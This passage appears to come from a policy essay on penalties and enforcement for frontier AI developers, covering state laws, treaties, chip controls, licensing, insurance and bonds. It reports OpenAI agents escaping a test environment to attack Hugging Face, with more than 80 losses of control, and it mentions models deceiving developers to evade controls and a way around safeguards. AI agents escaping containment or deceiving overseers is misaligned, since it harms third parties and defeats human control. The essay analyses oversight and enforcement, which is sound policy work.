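The threshold for a critical safety incident is high. Stolen weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or bodily injury, and most other harm counts only if it is catastrophic. The attack on Hugging Face killed or injured nobody and was not catastrophic. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The late amendments had narrowed some of the categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

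Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks California should have adopted his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, for violations that damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety. If the computing power had cost $1 billion, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $100 million. This is much more than SB 53 allows, but still too little to deter the $60 billion developer.

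The critics are right about incident reports, but the rest of SB 53 applies even if nobody is harmed. A large developer's framework has to cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If OpenAI promised isolated test environments and constant monitoring in its framework but failed to provide them, California could seek a penalty for that failure alone. If the framework contained only general statements about internal risks, California might have nothing to enforce.

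California sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November, but under older and broader laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on state laws against unfair competition and public nuisance (conduct that harms a whole community). It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also reports that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI reported these incidents itself, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that they were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

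OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The company has also published technical and independent reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

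The attorney general probably chose the older laws because they offer remedies that SB 53 doesn't. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It is also asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted once against each of the two named companies, the total would be $400,000, so the order and the profits matter far more unless the court counts a violation for each person misled. SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place, so the state could still add an SB 53 claim later.

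### What California still has to decide

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, examines how California should implement SB 53. It finds that basic choices remain open more than a year after the governor signed the law, including which companies it should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through information about incidents. It recommends a stronger system of outside evaluation, better reporting of serious incidents and state preparation for AI that can automate AI research.

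The report describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws. The low penalty is less of a flaw for that purpose, because the state mainly needs developers to disclose what they know. But a $1 million fine is least likely to secure disclosure from a developer with something embarrassing to hide. The people who understand these laws best often go on to work for the companies or agencies concerned. Since the report, one writer has joined Anthropic, another works for California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI. These moves don't undermine the findings.

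From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual, anonymised summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The first summary could leave out the attack on Hugging Face, the best-known AI incident of 2026, because the state didn't count it as a critical safety incident.

### Do these laws reward vague frameworks?

SB 53 gives developers a reason to be vague, because they could be penalised for breaking any precise promise. OpenAI had a defence against one of the two accusations it faced because the wording was open to argument. In the other case, its framework specified four categories and three tiers, so an outsider could spot a gap by reading the published reports. A lawyer might well advise another developer to promise to "assess loss-of-control risk as appropriate" and leave out the tiers.

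It is harder to tell whether developers are already doing this. Stelling and colleagues found the frameworks vague before SB 53 took effect, and developers had been weakening their commitments for other reasons. OpenAI's May document suggests that the law can also make a promise more precise, although OpenAI also had other regulations in mind when writing it. A fair test would compare the same developers' frameworks before and after January 2026 and allow for changes they would have made anyway.

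Some parts of the laws limit how much a vague framework can protect a developer. A framework that said almost nothing about a required topic might not count as a "compliant document", and this is easier to argue in New York, where the law requires detail. The bans on false statements apply however vague the framework is. Illinois's auditors may help less than they appear to, because a vague framework is easy to comply with and therefore easy to audit.

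Developers might also put their more ambitious promises in a separate document and argue that only their more cautious document is the legal framework. SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so a court could decide that both documents count. OpenAI would then be bound by its Preparedness Framework as well as the document it published for regulators, regardless of what it had called the latter.

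With a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, a developer gains fairly little by keeping its framework vague. It would gain more if legislators raised the maximum enough to deter a large developer, because breaking a precise commitment might then cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Legislators would therefore need to set minimum content at the same time, for example by requiring each framework to name its thresholds, its tests and who runs them. Letting a regulator reject weak frameworks, as Braithwaite proposed, would be more effective, but the regulator would need enough expertise to recognise them.

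## Which sanctions from trade regimes have been proposed for AI developers?

Several groups of researchers have proposed sanctions, borrowed from trade agreements and arms control, that would cut off AI developers' access to chips or customers. Such a loss could cost a large developer billions, while the fines in American AI laws are far too small to deter one. Most of the proposals target countries and would affect a company only through its government.

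Four proposals contain most of the ideas. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a new international body to certify whether each country supervises its AI companies adequately. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would stop every country from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" for large training runs. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a treaty under which public AI safety institutes could have a risky project paused.

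| Proposal | What the sanction withholds | Breach | Who decides | How it escalates | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Markets for AI products, and chips | A country's oversight falls below international standards | The certifying body, while member countries enforce the result | Loss of certification, then trade bans | The country regains certification (implied) |
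| Scher and colleagues | Chips and other trade | A country allows training or research beyond the treaty's limits | A council of the United States and China | More monitoring or surrender of chips, then sanctions, then sabotage or force | The members certify that the activity has stopped |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Chips and licences to use them | Training above a cap on computing power | Regulators | Refusal of chips or licences, then seizures and fines | The regulator issues a new licence (implied) |
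| Scholefield and colleagues | Permission to continue development | A model poses an unacceptable risk | AI safety institutes | Governments pause the project | The institutes accept that the risk has fallen (implied) |

Apart from the fines, these sanctions are mostly remedies, so they have the same weakness as the WTO's remedies. If a country stops an illegal training run when told to, it still keeps what its researchers learned from it.

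### Withholding chips

Withholding chips is a promising sanction because so few companies can make them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, which drafted the treaty, points out that American companies design most AI chips and TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the processors. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced ones. A coalition of the United States, China and their close allies could therefore cut off almost anyone else. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) mentions a similar idea from the researcher Belfield, a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

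The treaty by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed procedure:

1. A country that suspects a breach notifies the other country, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself.
2. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the council can investigate. It can demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours.
3. If the council finds a breach, it can require closer monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".
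4. Protective Actions range from cyberattacks on a project to seizing or destroying its chips. Except in an emergency, members first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.
5. The actions must end once the members certify that the dangerous activity has stopped. They also end if the country verifiably surrenders or destroys the chips, or if the country taking action decides that the threat is over.

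Countries outside the treaty would get no chips from its members and would face the same escalation. The MIRI team also proposes banning imports of AI services from these countries, partly to stop companies there from undercutting competitors that have to pay for safety measures.

This procedure is much faster than the WTO's, but the council starts with two members and acts only by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. Most frontier developers are in those two countries. Any member with credible evidence may still take Protective Actions without the council's approval, and the council reviews them afterwards. Against the United States and China, the treaty therefore seems to rely more on the threat of sabotage or bombing of data centres than on agreed trade sanctions.

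### Withholding a market or the benefits of membership

Trager and colleagues propose that countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries. Trade sanctions hurt the country that imposes them, so each country would rather let others impose them. To address this, they suggest requiring every country to write the ban into its own laws as a condition of certification. A country that refused would risk losing its own access to the market, so countries would have to act together to avoid imposing sanctions. The scheme is modeled partly on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publishes lists of countries that fall short.

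An agreement could also offer members benefits and withdraw them after a breach. The MIRI team proposes giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters for approved uses and helping poorer members with technology and costs. Scholefield and colleagues describe several proposals for joint research laboratories. Withdrawing such benefits does little harm to the other members and is easy to reverse. But it would mainly affect countries that need the help, and the United States and China do not.

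### Punishing a country for what a company did

Under the certification scheme, the international body would assess whether the United States supervises its AI companies properly. If an American developer skipped an outside test it had promised to run, that alone might not change the result. The promise would matter only if the international standard also required the test.

If the body withdrew certification, other countries would have to shut out products built with any American model, including those of developers that had kept their promises. Those developers would then have a strong reason to press their government to punish the offender, but they would also be penalized for a breach they had not committed. Many countries would also hesitate to ban products that their own businesses use every day.

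Trager and colleagues also propose that companies themselves should need a licence to train models above a computing threshold. Scholefield and colleagues explain that cloud companies could refuse to serve developers without one. Al Ramiah and colleagues include offline licensing, in which, roughly, a chip's firmware permits a limited amount of use before the chip needs a new code from the regulator. If a developer skipped a promised test, the regulator could withhold the next code until the developer ran the test.

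*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements. Three include offline licensing of chips, two include licences for developers or users, and four include a kill switch. Revoking a licence or using a kill switch would affect a developer much sooner than an export ban, because a ban leaves the developer with the chips it already has.

Revoking a developer's licence could also interrupt its existing services, because they may run on the same chips that train new models. Ideally, a regulator would block only the training. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to distinguish training from the running of existing services, but chips that could do this automatically and resist tampering still need development. Older chips might need to be retrofitted or replaced before such a scheme could cover them.

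### When chip-based sanctions stop working

A chip-based sanction fails if a country or company can carry on using hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into controlling the chips in monitored data centres, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They ask at what facility size each task becomes infeasible.

Inspectors can cut power to a monitored data centre of any size and follow each new chip from the factory to its destination, so neither method has a clear size below which it stops working. Finding hidden chips gets much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia AI chip). A facility of that size draws about 10 megawatts and has conspicuous cooling equipment. One with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like that on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

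How much this matters depends on where an agreement sets its limit. Scher and colleagues propose prohibiting training runs above 10^24 computing operations, Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a limit of 10^25, and two other proposals in the comparison set it at 10^27. The table shows how long each facility would take to reach these limits, assuming its chips run at 40% of their rated speed.

| Facility (H100-equivalents) | Can outsiders find it if nobody hides it? | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^25 | Time to reach 10^27 |
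|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Very unlikely | 293 days | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | Much harder | 29 days | 293 days | 80 years |
| 10,000 | Mostly | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Yes | 7 hours | 3 days | 293 days |

A facility too small to find reliably could break the strictest limit in a month. Breaking the loosest limit within a year would take a facility large enough to notice, but that limit permits much more powerful models. The problem gets worse over time because the computing power needed for a given capability falls. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it falls by two-thirds each year, so a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years.

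Deliberate hiding also makes detection harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. They estimate that roughly a million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced so far might remain unaccounted for. Their figure of 10,000 is based on a single analysis of satellite images, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

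Hidden chips are a bigger problem for a treaty against superintelligence than for ordinary safety promises. A government can hide a project in a warehouse, but a frontier developer needs huge data centres to serve its customers, and regulators can easily find them. If the developer skips a promised test, the hard part is proving the breach and deciding to act.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, penalized countries that did not join by limiting their trade in those chemicals. From 1990, members had to stop importing the main ones, including CFCs, from non-members, and from 1993 they also had to stop exporting them to non-members. Members could exempt a non-member that met the same limits, and they can suspend the trading rights of a member that breaks the rules. Every UN member state eventually joined. The trade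 limits probably helped, but so did financial aid for poorer countries and the arrival of affordable substitutes.

The import ban that Trager and colleagues propose works much like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, although they name bodies for aviation, shipping and finance as their models. The protocol's history also suggests that their ban is too ambitious. Its members considered restricting goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents, and concluded in 1993 that this was not feasible. Customs officers would have a similar problem with a car part, because they couldn't tell by inspecting it whether an engineer had designed it with an uncertified AI model. A ban on the AI services themselves would be easier to enforce.

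### A sanction on a single factory

The US–Mexico–Canada Agreement, which took effect in July 2020, has a labour mechanism that targets individual workplaces, such as a Mexican factory that the United States believes is denying its workers the right to form a union or bargain collectively.

1. The United States asks Mexico to review the factory. Mexico has 10 days to agree and 45 days to carry out the review. Meanwhile, the United States can delay the final settlement of customs duties on the factory's goods, so that any higher duties can also cover goods imported during the review.
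2. If Mexico finds a violation, the two governments try to agree on a plan to correct it.
3. If they disagree, an independent panel can examine the case and ask to visit the factory.
4. If the violation continues, the United States can remove the factory's tariff benefits or impose other penalties until the factory corrects it. After an earlier violation, the sanctions can extend to the owner's other factories that make similar goods. After two, the United States can refuse the goods entirely.

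The first case, in May 2021, concerned a vote on a union contract at General Motors' factory in Silao. The workers rejected the contract in a second vote that August and later chose an independent union. The factory kept its tariff benefits throughout.

For AI, the equivalent of a factory could be one model or one data centre. A government could restrict a model until the developer ran the promised test, extend the restriction to the developer's other models after a second breach, and ban the developer from the market after a third. The closest proposal above is a chip licence that a regulator could withhold from a single data centre.

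The government would need to withdraw some benefit other than low tariffs, since countries generally charge no tariffs on AI services delivered online. It would also have to accept the same treatment of its own companies. The labour mechanism is lopsided, because Mexico can use it against an American workplace only if the workplace is already under an order from the US labour board. An AI agreement that gave American developers similar protection would exempt many of the companies it most needed to cover.

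### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a trade instrument that tells an individual company it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving access to its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees.

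According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, the letter relied on a regulation about military intelligence and a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. The letter warned that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards on cybersecurity tasks, and called the issue narrow. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes this as the first known use of American export controls on a specific frontier model for national security reasons.

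Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone, including Americans. The department later allowed some trusted partners access, then withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June. The episode lasted 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

The department gave national security as its grounds for the restriction. It was not enforcing a voluntary commitment, and could have sent the same letter to a developer that had made none. But the restriction showed that the US government can get a frontier model taken off the market almost at once, without new legislation or proof that the developer deceived anyone.

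Such a restriction can cost far more than the fines in state AI laws. The $60 billion developer would lose about $148 million if it had to take its new model off sale for 18 days, which is 148 times California's maximum fine for one violation. If the chance of being caught were 25%, the model would have to be off sale for about 120 days to deter the developer from skipping a 30-day test. Six days without any revenue would have the same effect. These figures assume that customers return afterwards, and the cost would be higher if they didn't.

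Many of the objections were about procedure. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* examined it. A congressional letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) asked who would decide whether to restore access and whether other developers had received similar letters. In July, the official in charge of export controls told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

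These objections would be even more serious if a government used the same power to enforce safety promises. A developer can't avoid a sanction if it doesn't know what conduct triggers one, and it has little reason to correct a problem if nobody tells it what would end the sanction.

### Costs, evasion and trade law

Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, argues that the restriction also undermined the administration's own plan to spread American AI around the world. He was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance programmes, and he recalls that the revelations led foreign customers to look for alternatives to American technology. A European Commission vice-president called the restriction "another wake-up call". Some 46 countries are now putting public money into about 135 AI projects of their own, but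 many of these presumably began before June, so they don't show how much business the restriction cost.

CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, considers the order unworkable because software crosses borders easily. It notes that China reportedly gained access to Mythos despite restrictions. In the same month, the US commerce secretary proposed giving "trusted partners" privileged access to the latest models. That would make access a benefit of membership, and CEPA warns that Washington could withdraw that access at will. Allies might object less to a suspension that applied equally to Americans and foreigners and ended when the developer passed a specified test.

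A ban could also violate WTO rules, which prohibit most bans on imports and exports of goods, with exceptions for purposes such as protecting human life and national security. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against an American ban on shrimp from countries that the United States had not certified as protecting sea turtles. One reason was that the ban excluded even shrimp caught by turtle-safe methods if they came from an uncertified country. Certifying countries' AI oversight would raise the same objection, because a ban would shut out a careful developer in a badly regulated country. The United States later made its shrimp rules more flexible, and the Appellate Body accepted them in 2001, so a more flexible AI ban might also be accepted.

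A government would probably rely on the WTO's security exception to defend trade restrictions on chips and powerful models. The United States maintains that each country judges its own security needs, but WTO panels have disagreed. China challenged American chip controls at the WTO in December 2022. A country that lost such a case could block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has too few members to hear cases, so it might worry more about retaliation than about the law. It would be much easier to defend a domestic licensing rule under which any developer, American or foreign, would lose its licence for skipping a promised test.

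## Which sanctions from other regulatory regimes have been proposed for AI developers?

Most trade sanctions would reach an AI developer only through its government, but domestic regulators act on companies directly. They license aircraft, cap carbon emissions and make mining companies post bonds. Researchers have proposed adapting several of these schemes to AI. Most of these proposals would create new legal duties, so regulators could enforce a voluntary commitment only if a licence or certificate required the developer to keep it.

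### Permission to release a model

An American aircraft maker can't deliver a new type of airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design, and the FAA can ground the aircraft later if it proves unsafe. In June 2026 Amodei proposed a similar arrangement for frontier models, under which the government would block or reverse the release of any model that fell short of high safety standards. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) also calls for mandatory vetting and would keep a model off the market if it failed.

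*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes that Congress create an independent agency, possibly built around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that currently tests models only if developers volunteer them. The agency would spend 30 days reviewing each frontier model before release, largely while the developer ran its own tests. If a serious threat emerged later, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim. It could then order temporary restrictions, which it would have to justify in writing within 30 days. The restrictions would lapse if the agency missed a deadline. These rules would answer many of the complaints about the export controls that took two Anthropic models off the market in June, because the developer would know what the government objected to and how long the government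 had to prove its case.

A licence can deter a first breach if the breach is easy to detect. The $60 billion developer in the earlier example gains $247 million by skipping a 30-day test. If the list of licensed models is public, the regulator is almost certain to notice an unlicensed one. It could then deter the developer by suspending the model for more than 30 days, whereas it would need more than 120 days if the probability of detection were 25%.

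Deterring a developer from obtaining its licence dishonestly is much harder. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's employees. Two crashes then killed 346 people, and American prosecutors charged Boeing with deceiving the FAA about a flight-control system. The FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months. The crisis cost Boeing around $20 billion, compared with a criminal fine of about $244 million. The grounding therefore hurt Boeing far more than the fine did, but the risk of being grounded had not prevented the deception.

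Licensing also needs a capable regulator. CAISI has roughly 30 staff, according to Rasser, and Sexton puts its budget at $15 million and wants at least $100 million a year. Sexton also worries that a president could use licensing to block models for reasons other than safety. Rasser would give the agency's leaders fixed terms, fund it from the federal budget instead of industry fees, and let courts review its decisions. He argues that the risk of companies capturing such an agency is strictly lower than under current arrangements, in which a private report from Amazon set off the June restrictions. That may be too confident, because a permanent agency would make many more decisions than the government makes now, so companies would have more to gain from influencing it.

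A release licence also does not cover models that a developer uses internally, so it would not have applied to the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face from a test environment. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the legislative principles Amodei published in November would require developers to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would let the authorities halt training, internal use or release.

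### A certificate that protects against lawsuits

A regulator can also offer developers something valuable and take it away after a breach. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a safe harbour, which is legal protection that lasts as long as a company meets stated conditions. The proposal builds on the idea of "regulatory markets", in which companies choose between competing private regulators.

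1. A government commission licenses private bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry.
2. A developer can ask one of these bodies for a certificate. The body sets safety standards and audits the developer once a year.
3. While the developer holds the certificate, people harmed by a user's misuse of its models can't sue it for negligence or similar wrongs. The protection doesn't apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
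4. The private body can withdraw the protection if the developer doesn't comply.
5. The commission can close down a negligent private body, in which case every developer it certified loses protection.

The last step is meant to stop developers from choosing the most lenient auditor, since each would suffer if another of the auditor's clients caused a disaster. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so a single auditor might certify most of them. The commission might well decide not to punish a lax auditor if that meant also punishing several innocent companies.

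The FTC has used a similar arrangement for children's privacy, under which companies can satisfy the rules by following an approved private programme. In 2014 TRUSTe, which ran one of these programmes and sold other privacy seals, paid $200,000 to settle FTC charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly checks it had promised. Ball's commission would need to supervise its auditors much more closely than the FTC supervised TRUSTe.

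The deterrent effect depends on how much the protection is worth. Suppose lawsuits over misuse would cost the $60 billion developer an average of $400 million a year if it had no certificate, and it would lose its certificate for a year if an auditor found that it had skipped a promised test. With a 90% chance of detection, its expected loss would be $360 million, more than the $247 million gain. With a 25% chance, the expected loss would be $100 million, and the developer would skip the test. Nobody yet knows what such lawsuits would cost. If courts are reluctant to blame developers for what users do, the certificate will be worth little, and the threat of losing it will be a weak deterrent.

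Ball's proposal would leave developers liable for harm from their own use of a model, including harm from a model that escapes during internal use. This seems right, but it means that a certificate would have made little difference to OpenAI's legal position after the Hugging Face attack. The proposal mainly gives developers a reason to prevent customers from misusing their models.

Amodei opposes the safe harbour at the centre of this design. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability. OpenAI also opposes blanket safe harbours. At least two of the biggest developers are therefore not asking for one, though developers might still accept one if a legislature offered it.

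### How California dropped the reward

California's SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, began as a certification scheme. Under an early version, a court would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if its model was certified when an injury happened, though the injured person could have tried to prove otherwise. Legislators later removed this presumption (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026).

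Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Audits are voluntary, and failing to meet a standard under the act does not by itself create liability. A developer that declines an audit therefore gives up only one piece of evidence in its defence, and it might prefer to do so, since an audit that found serious problems could presumably help the plaintiff. SB 813 deters a first breach only slightly and provides no way to correct a continuing one.

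The sanctions in SB 813 fall on auditors. The state will designate some of them as "independent verification organizations" and must set up procedures to suspend or end a designation, for example over a conflict of interest. Developers can pay these auditors at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register if they check systems that companies need to comply with state law. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that the state can remove an auditor from the register and refer it to the attorney general. These rules should make audits more trustworthy, which would help enforcement if another law made the audits compulsory, as Illinois has done.

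California may go further. On 18 September Newsom ordered officials to speed up both laws and asked for expert recommendations by 16 November on placing verifiers inside frontier companies and creating a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models. OpenAI supported the two laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they could add to a patchwork of different standards, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

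### Tradable permits for computing power

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes a permit market for large training runs, similar to the European Union's carbon market. A regulator would cap the total computing power available for these runs, and developers would need permits for the share they used. The EU caps emissions from power stations and factories and makes them hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Companies can trade the permits, so those that can cut emissions cheaply have a reason to do so.

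Independent evaluators would also assess each developer's safeguards, and a developer with weak ones would need more permits for the same amount of computing. Suppose one permit covers 10^24 operations and costs $1 million, so a run of 10^26 operations normally needs 100 permits. A developer that passes an outside test might need only 80, while one that skips it needs 150. Skipping the test would cost an extra $70 million. That is too little to deter the $60 billion developer, which gains $247 million, but it would be enough if the price of a permit rose above about $3.5 million.

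This would work on a first breach, because the developer pays more as soon as it trains with weak safeguards. It would work less well on a developer that lied about its computing power. Christoph would rely on random audits and escalating penalties, but suggests no amounts. If a developer saved $100 million by underreporting and had a 10% chance of being caught by an audit, it would have to pay more than $1 billion in total when caught to make underreporting unprofitable on average. The penalty in the European market can be much lower, at €100 per tonne plus adjustments for inflation, because independent verifiers check every plant's emissions each year. A company that pays the penalty must still hand over the missing permits.

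Christoph acknowledges that developers might split up training to stay below the threshold. Deciding what counts toward the total is a harder problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether it should include failed training runs or the computing power used to generate training data. A regulator could answer each question, but the answers would need frequent revision and developers would look for gaps. Computing power is also an imperfect guide to danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model, outperformed many larger ones at coding and mathematics, and that models can perform better by spending longer on a question.

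Christoph proposes counting computing power mainly because regulators can measure it without subjective judgements. But the risk adjustment would require such judgements, since evaluators would have to decide whose safeguards were better. A large developer might also buy more permits than it needed in order to hold back its competitors, which would be easier in a market with few buyers.

### Bonds and compulsory insurance

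A 1977 federal law requires American coal companies to post a bond before they start mining. The regulator returns the money once the company has restored the land, or uses it to restore the land if the company doesn't. There seems to be no detailed proposal for frontier developers to post similar bonds, but bonds could suit some of their commitments well.

Suppose the $60 billion developer deposits $250 million before each release and gets it back when an outside laboratory confirms that the developer has completed the promised test. If the developer skips the test, it can't produce the confirmation and loses the money, so the regulator doesn't have to discover or prove the violation. The deposit therefore only has to exceed the $247 million gain, whereas a fine would have to exceed $986 million at a detection probability of 25%. If the deposit earned no interest and the developer could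 otherwise earn 10% a year, a two-month deposit would cost an honest developer about $4 million.

Such a bond would deter a first breach better than most of the alternatives, as long as the developer could show that it had kept its promise. This is easy to show for a promise to run a test, but very hard for a promise to keep model weights secure. A dishonest developer could also choose a lenient testing laboratory. Regulators also have to require actual money rather than a developer's assurance that it can pay. Some American states let large coal companies rely on their own financial strength instead of posting a bond, and several of those companies, including Peabody Energy, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016.

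Insurance has attracted more interest. In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed making developers liable for harm from advanced AI even if they had been careful, and requiring them to carry insurance. He also wanted courts to award extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, because nobody could collect full damages after a catastrophe. Cristian Trout also proposed compulsory insurance that year, modelled on the nuclear power industry's. American nuclear plants generally carry about $500 million of private insurance each, and the industry shares the cost of larger accidents up to a total of roughly $16 billion.

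Insurance partly solves the problem of a developer that can't pay for the harm it causes. Whether it prevents a breach depends on the amount of cover and on what the insurer knows. In the earlier example, skipping a test adds a 1% chance of a $100 billion accident. An insurer covering the first $20 billion might charge only $200 million more, which is less than the developer gains by skipping the test. The cover would have to exceed about $25 billion to remove the gain, and the insurer would have to find out about the skipped test before setting the price. It could do this by inspecting the developer and making the test a condition of cover.

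Insurers might also refuse to offer cover. Ball notes that in the 1980s, vaccine makers, day-care centres and municipalities struggled to buy insurance because American liability law was uncertain. If insurers couldn't estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, a law requiring insurance might effectively ban frontier AI. A government could avoid this by capping liability or covering the largest losses itself, but taxpayers would then bear part of the risk.

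### Starting with persuasion

A regulator with several sanctions has to decide which to use first. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described enforcement as a pyramid. Regulators should settle most cases at the bottom, by persuasion. If that fails, they move up to warnings, then fines, then suspending or revoking the company's licence. They move back down when the company cooperates. Persuasion takes few resources and doesn't antagonise companies that want to obey the law, and it works better when companies know the regulator could impose much harsher sanctions.

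Suppose a developer must submit an outside audit by 31 January each year. In 2027 it misses the deadline, and the regulator calls to ask why. The developer submits the audit on 28 February, and the regulator records the delay but imposes no penalty. In 2028 the developer misses the deadline again.

The regulator's next step depends on whether the developer's correction in 2027 cleared its record. If it did, the regulator would start with another call, and the developer could submit every audit a month late without being fined. It would probably do so if each delay were worth $20 million, perhaps because engineers could work on a launch instead of preparing records. The regulator should therefore start with a harsher sanction the second time, such as a fine of $1 million for each day since the deadline. Submitting the audit on 28 February 2028 would then cost the developer $28 million, more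 than the delay was worth. If the audit still hadn't arrived by the end of March, the regulator could suspend the developer's permission to release new models until it did. Letting existing models stay in service would make the threat more believable, because a regulator would hesitate to cut off hospitals and businesses over a late audit.

The daily fine can be small because the regulator is waiting for the audit and will notice if it is late. But the developer keeps the $20 million from 2027. Graduated enforcement tolerates a first breach in order to prevent later ones, which is sensible for late paperwork but much riskier for an untested model. Braithwaite later defended starting with dialogue even when a nuclear plant breaks safety rules, unless there are compelling reasons not to. Releasing a dangerous model would surely be such a reason.

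Rasser's agency would also have a range of responses and would choose among them based on how dangerous the model is, regardless of the developer's record.

| Problem | Response |
|---|---|
| A narrow way around the model's safeguards | A patch and monitoring |
| The model gives moderate help to people who misuse it | Conditional release, narrower access and more logging |
| A high-risk capability with safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and compulsory fixes |
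| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order, a classified review and the involvement of other agencies |

This corrects the main weakness of starting with persuasion, because the agency could respond strongly to a serious first problem. But Rasser's responses are all remedies rather than penalties, so a developer that had ignored three warnings would face the same response as one that reported a problem itself. A better scheme would consider both the danger and the developer's record, and would fine developers that put off solving a problem until the agency forced them to.

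### Duties without sanctions

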